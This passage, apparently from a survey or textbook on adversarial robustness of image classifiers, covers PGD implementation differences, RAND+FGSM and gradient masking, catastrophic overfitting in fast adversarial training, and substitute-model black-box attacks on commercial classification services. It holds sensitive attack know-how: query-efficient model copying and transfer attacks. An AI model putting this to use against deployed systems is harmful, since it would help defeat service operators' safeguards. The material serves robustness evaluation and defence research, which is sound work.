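The evaluator should also check the predicted label after every step. With a fixed step size, a later step can move an image that fooled the model back into a region where the model classifies it correctly. *AttackBench* notes that many implementations return only the last image, even if an earlier one fooled the model.

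These precautions make a thorough evaluation computationally intensive. Running 1,000 steps from ten starting points on 10,000 test images takes up to 100 million gradient computations, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. An evaluator can reduce this number by dropping each image as soon as one run succeeds, so a weak defence takes much less computation to test than a strong one.

### What the path of an attack reveals

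Some researchers hope to learn more from the loss curve than whether the attack worked properly. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether the path of a PGD attack shows how robust a network is. Durgule used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and trained three copies of a small network with two convolutional layers. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training, one at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 0.2.

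The attack took 20 steps of 0.25ε, enough to cross the budget twice. To measure accuracy, Durgule ran it with three restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded every step of a single run on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss levelled off before the twentieth step, which suggests that the attack had enough steps from that starting point.

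The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is, because the two networks' accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 percentage points. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies are 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar curves are what one would expect if loss curves did reflect robustness. A fair test would compare curves from attacks at ε = 0.2.

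The results for gradient direction are more convincing, because the gradients and the similar accuracies were both measured at ε = 0.1. Durgule calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps. At the first step, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The two networks were about equally robust at ε = 0.1, so a steady gradient is a poor guide to robustness.

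Durgule favours a third measure, the step at which the network first gives a wrong answer. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, whereas many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. However, this measure is of little use for comparing the two adversarially trained networks at ε = 0.1. Of the images each network classified correctly, about 85% for the first and 89% for the second survived the attack even with three restarts, so the timing of failure can differ only among the small remainder. The plot of success against steps is also more useful to an evaluator, because it contains the same information and shows whether the attack has converged.

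### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench also shows how much ordinary PGD varies between libraries. It tested implementations from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors against five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. It kept each implementation's default settings, with a few exceptions, and allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

BIM and PGD work at a fixed budget, so the benchmark searched for the smallest ε at which each succeeded. The search took ten rounds, which left roughly 100 steps per round. The score compares the resulting perturbations with the smallest that any tested attack found, so it measures an attack's quality across all budgets rather than its success rate at one ε.

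The results below are for ℓ∞ attacks on three of the CIFAR-10 networks. One was trained to make certificates easier to prove, another was trained adversarially in a way meant to generalise to unfamiliar attacks, and the third relied on a defence that obscures its gradients.

| Implementation | Certified training | Adversarial training | Obscured gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, AdvLib | 94.2% | 97.3% | 81.9% |
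| PGD, Foolbox | 93.4% | 96.5% | 76.0% |
| PGD, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 95.0% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| PGD, DeepRobust | 94.7% | 85.4% | 81.7% |
| PGD, Torchattacks | 94.5% | 85.1% | 80.9% |
| FGSM, all five libraries tested | 84.1% | 62.1% | 51.8% |

FGSM has no step size or starting point to choose, and its score was the same in all five libraries. PGD scores on the same network differed by up to 12 points between libraries. Foolbox came second on the adversarially trained network and last on the one with obscured gradients, while the Toolbox was near the bottom on the first and top on the second. No library was best on every network, so an evaluator can't just pick the best one and trust its defaults.

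Foolbox's BIM did slightly better than its PGD on all three networks, with 95.1%, 98.3% and 83.5%. This suggests that random starts matter less than the other settings, but it doesn't show that they are harmful, because each attack used its own default settings.

Some of the larger gaps in the benchmark come from particular choices in the code. The Toolbox's version of APGD, the variant of PGD with an automatic step size, uses five random starts by default, while the original uses one. When the number of passes is fixed, the extra starts leave fewer passes for the rest of the search. This accounts for the Toolbox's very low score under the ℓ1 norm. The gap was smaller under ℓ∞, where the Toolbox version scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10 and the original scored 97.5%.

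On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the AdvLib version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy, whereas AdvLib uses a loss based on the differences between logits. The change of loss may not fully explain the gap, since the original did very well on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy.

Averaged over all five CIFAR-10 networks, BIM from Foolbox scored 94.6% under ℓ∞, compared with 97.6% for the best attack and 62.9% for FGSM. The attacks that ranked first all changed their step size as they ran. BIM with a sensible fixed step still came close to the best attack, so most of the improvement over FGSM came from taking many steps. Cinà and colleagues conclude that practitioners should inspect an implementation before relying on it, because small differences in code can change how robust a model appears.

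### Tuning an attack to the model

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an evaluator gains by choosing the settings separately for each model. It started from FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. One run gives the accuracy at every budget ε, because the evaluator can count the images whose smallest perturbation lies within each ε. FMN is a different attack from PGD, but it also takes repeated gradient steps and depends on similar settings.

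Mura and colleagues combined three losses with several rules for updating the perturbation and the step size, which gave twelve versions of the attack. They ran these against twelve of the strongest public defences, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. For each version and each model, an automatic search tried 32 combinations of settings and kept the one with the smallest median perturbation. They tuned the attack on one set of images and tested it on 1,000 others.

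On the nine CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, the best of three tuned versions of FMN left accuracy 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points lower than FMN with its original settings. On one model, accuracy was 59.6% instead of 63.5%. The gain over APGD was much smaller. Compared with the better of two APGD versions for each model, the tuned attack left accuracy 0.1 to 1.4 points lower on seven models and 0.2 points higher on the other two. With 1,000 test images, 0.1 points is a single image. On the three ImageNet models at ε = 4/255, the tuned attack left accuracy 0.5 to 1.1 points lower than APGD did.

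These models are robust because of adversarial training and had already been tested against several other attacks, so large drops were unlikely. The gains are still big enough to reverse the ranking of two defences whose published accuracies differ by one or two percentage points.

The best settings also varied greatly between models. One version of the attack was among the top three for all nine CIFAR-10 models, but its best initial step size ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. Tuning one version on a batch of 128 images took Mura and colleagues about four and a half minutes, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run of the attack.

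## RAND+FGSM: a random step before the gradient step

RAND+FGSM computes a single gradient, as FGSM does, but at a random point close to the image. Tramèr and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as R+FGSM. They suspected that networks trained on single-step adversarial examples had learned to make the gradient at each image misleading without becoming robust, and they wanted an attack that would reveal this with little computation.

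### How single-step training goes wrong

Adversarial training with FGSM adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the examples FGSM produces. Training can do this by making the network robust, so that no allowed change does much harm, or by making the loss surface curve sharply near each image, so that the gradient there leads the attack to harmless changes. In the second case, FGSM examples have a low loss although harmful examples exist elsewhere in the ℓ∞ ball, and the training objective does not penalise this. Tramèr and colleagues call such a solution a degenerate minimum. It is a case of gradient masking, which some other defences have built in from the start.

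They found signs of it in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with Step-LL, the one-step attack aimed at the least likely class. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss Step-LL reached with the loss an iterative attack reached. The ratio was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the trained one. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's gradient pointed in a less useful direction but had not vanished, since its average norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

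Step-LL examples computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3. If training had only made the network resistant to Step-LL perturbations, the two rates should have been similar, so training had also made the attack produce weaker examples.

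### The algorithm and the cost of the noise

The attacker first moves every pixel up or down at random by a noise scale r, which must be smaller than ε. The rest of the budget goes into an ordinary gradient-sign step from the new point:

x′ = x + r · sign(z), where the entries of z are independent normal random numbers

x″ = x′ + (ε − r) · sign(∇ₓL(x′, y))

Only the sign of z matters, so each pixel first moves up or down by r with equal probability. The two steps together change a pixel by at most ε, so the attacker only has to clip the result to the valid pixel range. With r = 0 the attack is FGSM, and as r approaches ε it becomes random noise. Tramèr and colleagues write α instead of r, but α usually denotes the step size of BIM.

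The random step uses up part of the budget. Suppose the loss is linear, so the gradient is the same everywhere. If the coin toss moves a pixel in the harmful direction, the pixel ends at r + (ε − r) = ε from its original value, measured along the sign of the gradient. If the toss moves it the other way, it ends at −r + (ε − r) = ε − 2r. The average is ε − r, and the expected rise in the loss is therefore

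(1 − r/ε) × the rise under FGSM

With r = ε/2, half of the pixels end ε away from their original values and the other half return to them, so the attack raises the loss by half as much as FGSM does. With ε = 0.3 and r = 0.05, pixels move by 0.3 or 0.2, and the rise is five sixths of FGSM's. If r is larger than ε/2, pixels whose random step went against the gradient end on the wrong side of their original values. Repeating the attack with new random steps recovers little of the loss increase, because the steps average out over many pixels. For 784 pixels with gradients of equal size and r = ε/2, the standard deviation of the rise is only about 4% of its average.

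### A loss that misleads FGSM and BIM

The noise pays for itself when the gradient at the image is misleading. Take a made-up loss with a single pixel, where t is the change to the pixel and ε is 0.3. Near the original image the loss slopes the wrong way, and everywhere else it rises with t:

- L(t) = 1.04 + t for t below −0.02
- L(t) = 1 − t for t between −0.02 and 0.02
- L(t) = 0.96 + t for t above 0.02

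The loss is continuous, and its highest value within the budget is 1.26, at t = 0.3. At t = 0 the slope is −1, so FGSM lowers the pixel by 0.3 and ends at the lowest loss in the range.

| Attack | Final t | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| RAND+FGSM, r = 0.01 | −0.3 or −0.28 | 0.74 or 0.76 |
| RAND+FGSM, r = 0.05 | 0.2 or 0.3 | 1.16 or 1.26 |
| RAND+FGSM, r = 0.15 | 0 or 0.3 | 1 or 1.26 |
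| BIM, steps of 0.01 | near −0.02 | about 1.02 |

A random step of 0.01 leaves the pixel inside the misleading region, so the attack fails as badly as FGSM. A step of 0.05 moves it outside the region, where the gradient on either side points towards the true maximum. BIM climbs to the small peak at −0.02 and stays there however many steps it takes. PGD avoids that peak if its random start lies above 0.02, which happens 47% of the time, so with ten restarts it would almost certainly find the maximum. RAND+FGSM is in effect a very short PGD run that needs less computation.

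The noise scale should therefore be just large enough to leave the misleading region. More noise than that only reduces the share of ε left for the gradient step, and the average final loss falls from 1.21 at r = 0.05 to 1.13 at r = 0.15. Nobody knows the width of that region in advance, so an evaluator should try several values of r. At ε = 0.3, running FGSM and then RAND+FGSM with r = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.15 takes only four gradients per image, and the evaluator can combine the results image by image. A score reported without r is hard to interpret, because a badly chosen r can make the attack nearly useless.

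### The Inception v3 experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested the random step on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/256 with r = ε/2. They put it before Step-LL, so this is the least-likely-class version of RAND+FGSM. For comparison, they also ran two iterations of Step-LL. The table gives error rates.

| Network | Clean images | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two iterations of Step-LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
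| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 looks almost immune when tested only with Step-LL, which raises its error rate by less than five percentage points over clean images. Adding the random step raises the error rate to 64.8%, close to the undefended network's error rate under Step-LL. Step-LL examples computed from Inception v4's gradients caused an error rate of 36.3% on the trained network, also higher than the rate caused by Step-LL examples computed from its own gradients.

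The most informative comparison is between RAND+FGSM and the two-iteration attack. Both finish with a gradient step from a point near the image, but RAND+FGSM reaches that point with a random step, while the two-iteration attack follows the gradient. The random step worked better on the trained Inception v3, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this model's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The conclusion doesn't extend to the trained Inception ResNet v2, where two iterations still beat RAND+FGSM.

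The random step also made the attack stronger against the ordinary networks, although it would have halved the attack's effect if the loss were linear. Tramèr and colleagues take this as a sign that loss surfaces are generally less smooth near the images. A simpler reason may be that the total perturbation is smaller, because with r = ε/2 many pixels end where they started. Kurakin and colleagues had already found Step-LL slightly more damaging at ε = 4 than at ε = 16 on an undefended network. Running Step-LL at half the budget would have helped to separate the two explanations.

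On MNIST, the same group trained five networks with FGSM at ε = 0.3 and attacked each with FGSM and RAND+FGSM. The random step raised the error rate on four of them, in the worst case from 4.3% to 40.6%. The fifth network had the same architecture as the worst case but added input dropout, which deletes random pixels during training. Its error rate hardly changed (11.6% under FGSM, 11.1% under RAND+FGSM), presumably because the deletions varied the perturbations enough to stop the network from adapting to them.

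### Comparing the two scores

A random step weakens FGSM when the loss is smooth and strengthens it when the loss is masked, so the difference between the FGSM and RAND+FGSM scores can indicate masking. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, measured this difference on CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Their attack takes a uniform random step, as in PGD, followed by a full-sized gradient step. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

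| One-step attack used in training | Clean images | FGSM | FGSM from a random start | Seven gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% | 68.6% | 0.0% |
| Step-LL | 92.6% | 97.9% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 63.6% | 46.4% |
| Step-LL from a random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 56.6% | 34.1% |

RAND+FGSM is stronger than FGSM on the two networks that seven gradient steps break completely, and 8 to 10 points weaker on the two that are partly robust. If RAND+FGSM does clearly better than FGSM, an evaluator therefore has good reason to suspect gradient masking. But the attack can't measure how severe the masking is. The network trained on plain FGSM kept 68.6% accuracy against RAND+FGSM, even though its robust accuracy was zero.

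Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, used a similar comparison to see when masking begins. While training a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, they recorded the distance between its logits for FGSM and RAND+FGSM versions of the same images. The distance stayed small for roughly the first 8,000 training iterations and then grew. In a network trained with PGD, it stayed relatively small throughout. They also plotted the loss against the size of the FGSM step. The loss rose steadily, as it should, for the PGD-trained network but not for the FGSM-trained one. Both checks take very little computation, and the plot doesn't need a second kind of attack.

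### Training on RAND+FGSM

A random step can expose masking, but training with one does not necessarily prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on RAND+FGSM examples for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). It scored over 90% against RAND+FGSM but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. The network had adapted to RAND+FGSM much as others had adapted to FGSM.

The idea worked better after some changes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, drew the starting point uniformly from the whole ℓ∞ ball, took a full-sized gradient step and clipped the result to the budget. On MNIST they tested each change separately, with ten training runs per variant:

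| Random start | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moved by exactly 0.15 (RAND+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| Every pixel moved by exactly 0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform between −0.30 and 0.30 | 0.15 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform between −0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

With the original noise, the standard deviation is as large as the mean, so runs that differed only in their random seed produced very different networks. The 18.0% reported in 2017 may have come from an unlucky run.

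This method is attractive because it is fast. Training on PGD examples with N steps takes roughly N + 1 times as long as ordinary training, while using one gradient step only doubles the time. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Wong and colleagues reached 46.1% accuracy under PGD after 12 minutes of training. Training on seven-step PGD examples with the same engineering shortcuts reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. Because weak attacks had so often misled researchers, they also checked small MNIST networks by formal verification at ε = 0.1. This proved that the network trained with one step was robust on 96.8% of test images and the one trained with PGD on 96.7%.

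### Catastrophic overfitting

The method is fragile. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from the original image, the final network had 0% accuracy under PGD. The same happened when they kept the random start but doubled the gradient step to 16/255. In each case the network was fairly robust earlier in training but lost all its robustness within a couple of epochs, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

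Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring training with FGSM would have seen an improvement. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so after the collapse the gradient at the image carried almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the ball.

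The collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it does not require a large network. One of the filters had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the collapse could not be traced to particular filters.

With a random start, catastrophic overfitting begins at a larger ε, but it still happens. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255. Training with the random start of Wong and colleagues worked up to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger ε. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, the random start seemed to do harm, since training collapsed after three epochs with it but not without it. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat this compute-intensive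 experiment with other seeds.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit to more varied perturbations. RAND+FGSM with r = ε/2 moves each pixel by −ε, 0 or ε, so the network may learn to be robust only at those values. To support this explanation, they ran PGD on a collapsed network and found that successful perturbations tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the budget, while those for a robust network were mostly near the edge.

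Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed. They trained a network with ten-step PGD but changed every pixel of each example by exactly −ε or ε, which removed the variety in size. The network's accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. They argued that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. Some pixels start out in the wrong direction and end short of the ε limit, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With the settings of Wong and colleagues, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no randomness, and stopped before any collapse. Accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step.

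That is strong evidence for CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the kind of noise must matter as well as the length. Two of the MNIST variants take a full step of 0.30 and differ only in their noise. The root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.24 for both, before clipping to the valid range, yet one averaged 26.5% and the other 86.2%.

The noise in RAND+FGSM can also work for training. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) starts from the same random shifts of ±ε/2 and reports robustness comparable to methods that reuse earlier perturbations as starting points. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that adding noise to the training image also prevents the collapse, and attributes this to a more linear loss near the image rather than to greater variety in the data.

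Researchers on both sides agree that single-step training works only while the loss stays nearly linear within the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty, GradAlign, for low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at budgets of 16/255 and above, but made training about three times slower than FGSM alone.

### Fast training in 2026

More than twenty fast methods now exist. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained them with the same architecture, data and schedule, three times each. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, measured with AutoAttack:

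| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM from a uniform random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM (noise beyond the budget) | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT (a penalty on changes in the logits) | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

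FGSM training still scores 37.3% because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse. Pan and Yao say that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, these methods surpass PGD training only when it is done without weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights instead of those from a single training step. The benchmark gives the fast methods averaged weights, so PGD with averaging is the fairer comparison. It scores slightly higher than NuAT but takes more than twice as much computation. The order changes with the attack and the dataset. LIET, another single-step method, scored 56.0% on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD, against 54.2% for PGD training with averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the two were practically level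 under AutoAttack, at 19.9% and 19.8%.

ELLE, a method that penalises non-linearity, averaged 47.2% ± 8.8 accuracy over three runs under 50-step PGD, but 32.5% ± 25.3 under AutoAttack. If two of the runs gave similar results, the third must have scored about 37% under PGD and only about 3% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking that arises in single-step training can apparently make a 50-step attack overestimate robustness too.

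To study what a collapsed network has learned, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at some sizes, such as 2/255, and stayed high at others, such as 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network resists little beyond the perturbation sizes used in training. An evaluator can exploit this by running FGSM at several sizes up to the budget.

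Their training method, SORA, varies the step size for each pixel and shortens the steps when the loss becomes less linear. To predict a collapse, they compare the gradient used to build each example with the gradient at the finished example. Training already computes both, so the check adds almost no computation. In one run, the similarity between the two gradients began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly diverged.

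Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the collapse at similarly fine resolution and found that it took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. PGD with three steps of 2/255 missed the collapse altogether, and accuracy under that attack rose to 86%. The attack used too few steps, and those steps could cover at most 6/255 of an 8/255 budget.

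Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the accuracy under PGD. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to undo the damage. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. It is unclear whether losing these features causes the collapse or merely accompanies it.

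Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying training method starts from the same random-sign noise as RAND+FGSM, with r = ε/2, then takes a full gradient step and penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, nearly the same as PGD training with averaged weights, in about half the training time.

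Pan calculates that four successful runs are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also depends on good timing. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, it came one epoch later in one run, after the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The reset cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. In another run, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared, so nothing triggered the reset.

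## Substitute-model attacks: attacking a copy of the defended model

In a substitute-model attack, the attacker trains an imitation of the defended model (the target) and takes gradients from this imitation (the substitute). The attack can therefore succeed even when the target's own gradients are useless. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) designed the method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for an attacker who has no large dataset and cannot see the target's weights or probabilities, only the label it returns for each submitted input.

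### Training the substitute

A substitute needs labelled training data. The target supplies the labels, but the attacker still has to find inputs worth labelling. Papernot and colleagues first tried random points drawn with Gaussian noise, and the substitutes learned nothing useful, probably because noise looks nothing like real images. Their algorithm instead grows a training set from a few real examples:

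1. Collect a seed set of n inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Ask the target for the label of every new point.
3. Train the substitute from scratch on all the points labelled so far.
4. For each point x with label c, add the point x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x)), where F_c(x) is the substitute's probability for class c.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat for ρ rounds.

Step 4 is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the attacker uses only the row for class c. The formula resembles FGSM, but the attacker uses it to choose new inputs to send to the target. The attacker moves each point by λ per pixel in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, and the target's label for the new point shows whether the two models still classify it the same way.

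Every round doubles the training set. The attacker keeps the old labels, so the total number of queries equals the final size of the set:

queries = n · 2^ρ

With 100 seeds, six rounds take 6,400 queries and ten rounds take 102,400. So many queries can exceed the quota of a paid service or alert its operator. Reservoir sampling limits the growth. After σ ordinary rounds, the attacker picks κ points at random in each further round and augments only those, so the total becomes

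queries = n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries.

Papernot and colleagues also improved the imitation by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. They suggest that points otherwise drift out of the valid pixel range, where clipping spoils them. The reversal may also help because a positive λ raises the substitute's probability for the point's own class, which pushes points away from the boundaries the substitute has to learn, and a negative λ pushes them back. After nine rounds, the basic algorithm's substitute agreed with a neural-network target on 78.0% of test images. Reversing the sign raised agreement to 89.3%, and adding reservoir sampling as well lowered it to 82.9%.

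### The MetaMind experiment

MetaMind ran an online service that trained classifiers automatically. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST images and received access to a network with 94.97% accuracy, but they could not see its architecture or how it was trained. They ran the attack for six rounds with λ = 0.1, once from each of two seed sets. One set contained 150 images from the MNIST test set, and the other 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

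| Round | Points, MNIST seeds | Substitute accuracy | Points, hand-drawn seeds | Substitute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

They then ran FGSM on each substitute at ε = 0.3, using the 10,000 MNIST test images. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. About 5% of the errors would have occurred without any attack.

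The second substitute was 14 percentage points less accurate, but its examples were nearly as damaging. Similarly, in attacks on a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy, whose training set was expanded from 500 seed inputs, transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with about 71% accuracy. An inaccurate substitute can still be useful to an attacker if its gradients point in directions that also harm the target.

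The substitute can even be a much simpler model. With 800 queries and a logistic regression as the substitute, the attack caused error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, which made it easy to copy. None of these three models had a defence.

### Settings that decide the result

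The budget, ε, has the largest effect on the attack's success. The attack caused an error rate of 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5 on an MNIST network that Papernot and colleagues trained locally. The higher figure means little, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker erase the digit.

A large perturbation budget (ε) can also hide a badly trained substitute. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 halved the error rate to 10.82% at ε = 0.25 but barely changed it at ε = 0.5, where it was 82.07%. Extra rounds raised the error rate by 3 to 9 points at budgets up to 0.3, but lowered it by less than a point at 0.4 and above.

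The results of Papernot and colleagues at ε = 0.4 suggest that the substitute's architecture has more than the limited effect they describe. A substitute with the same architecture as the target caused an error rate of 75.7%, while eight other architectures caused between 43.5% and 66.0%. Removing all the convolutional layers caused the biggest drop. At still larger perturbations, the eight levelled off between 72% and 80%, so the architecture has a limited effect only when the perturbation is very strong. A gap of 32 percentage points due to the substitute alone could easily exceed the effect of a defence being tested.

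The attacker also chooses which attack to run on the substitute. Papernot and colleagues compared FGSM with a method that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and found that the two methods' adversarial examples transferred at similar rates when the total change was the same. Later evaluations often kept using FGSM, although an evaluator has the substitute's weights and could run any white-box attack on it.

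A low error rate under this attack can therefore be misleading. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3, found that the substitute attack caused only 1.31% errors at the same ε, and concluded that such training stops the attack. However, RAND+FGSM caused many errors on one of the MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues later trained in much the same way. When Papernot and colleagues trained at ε = 0.15 instead, the substitute attack at 0.3 caused more errors than FGSM applied directly to the network (38.54% against 10.12%), which is a warning sign of masked gradients.

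### When the substitute is poor

The attack works well on MNIST partly because digits are easy to learn from a few thousand examples. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried it on CIFAR-10 in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*. Their defence replaces the last layers of a network with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label and have no gradient. They attacked the networks with and without this defence, and the results without it show how strong the attack was.

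| Network | ε | Substitute accuracy (undefended / defended target) | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 45.6% / 44.1% | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 42.8% / 44.4% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 45.5% / 43.0% | 47.2% | 44.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 42.1% / 40.1% | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.4 | 70.1% / 78.1% | 45.7% | 43.1% |

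The forest made almost no difference in this test, although Ding and colleagues count the substitute attack among those their defence resists. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of about 0.03, the defended VGG-16 withstood 87.5% of the attacks and the undefended VGG-16 withstood 86.9%. An optimisation-based attack run directly on the undefended network succeeded every time, but the substitute was so poor that any network would have looked robust against attacks built on it.

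More queries would probably not have made the substitutes much more accurate. The attack started from 1,500 seed photographs and ran five rounds, which produced 48,000 points, almost as many as the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. A network trained on the real images reached 93.5% accuracy, while the substitutes stayed below 46%. Points made by shifting 1,500 photographs a little at a time evidently contain much less information than 48,000 different photographs.

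Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on adversarial examples and gave them a map of the image's edges as an extra input. Borji's substitutes learned from the target's logits, which reveal more than labels do, but trained for only five epochs. These are accuracies for the networks trained with PGD at a budget of 32/255:

| Dataset | Clean images | Substitute attack | PGD on the network itself |
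|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.6% | 70.0% | 39.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 32.8% | 27.9% | 7.3% |

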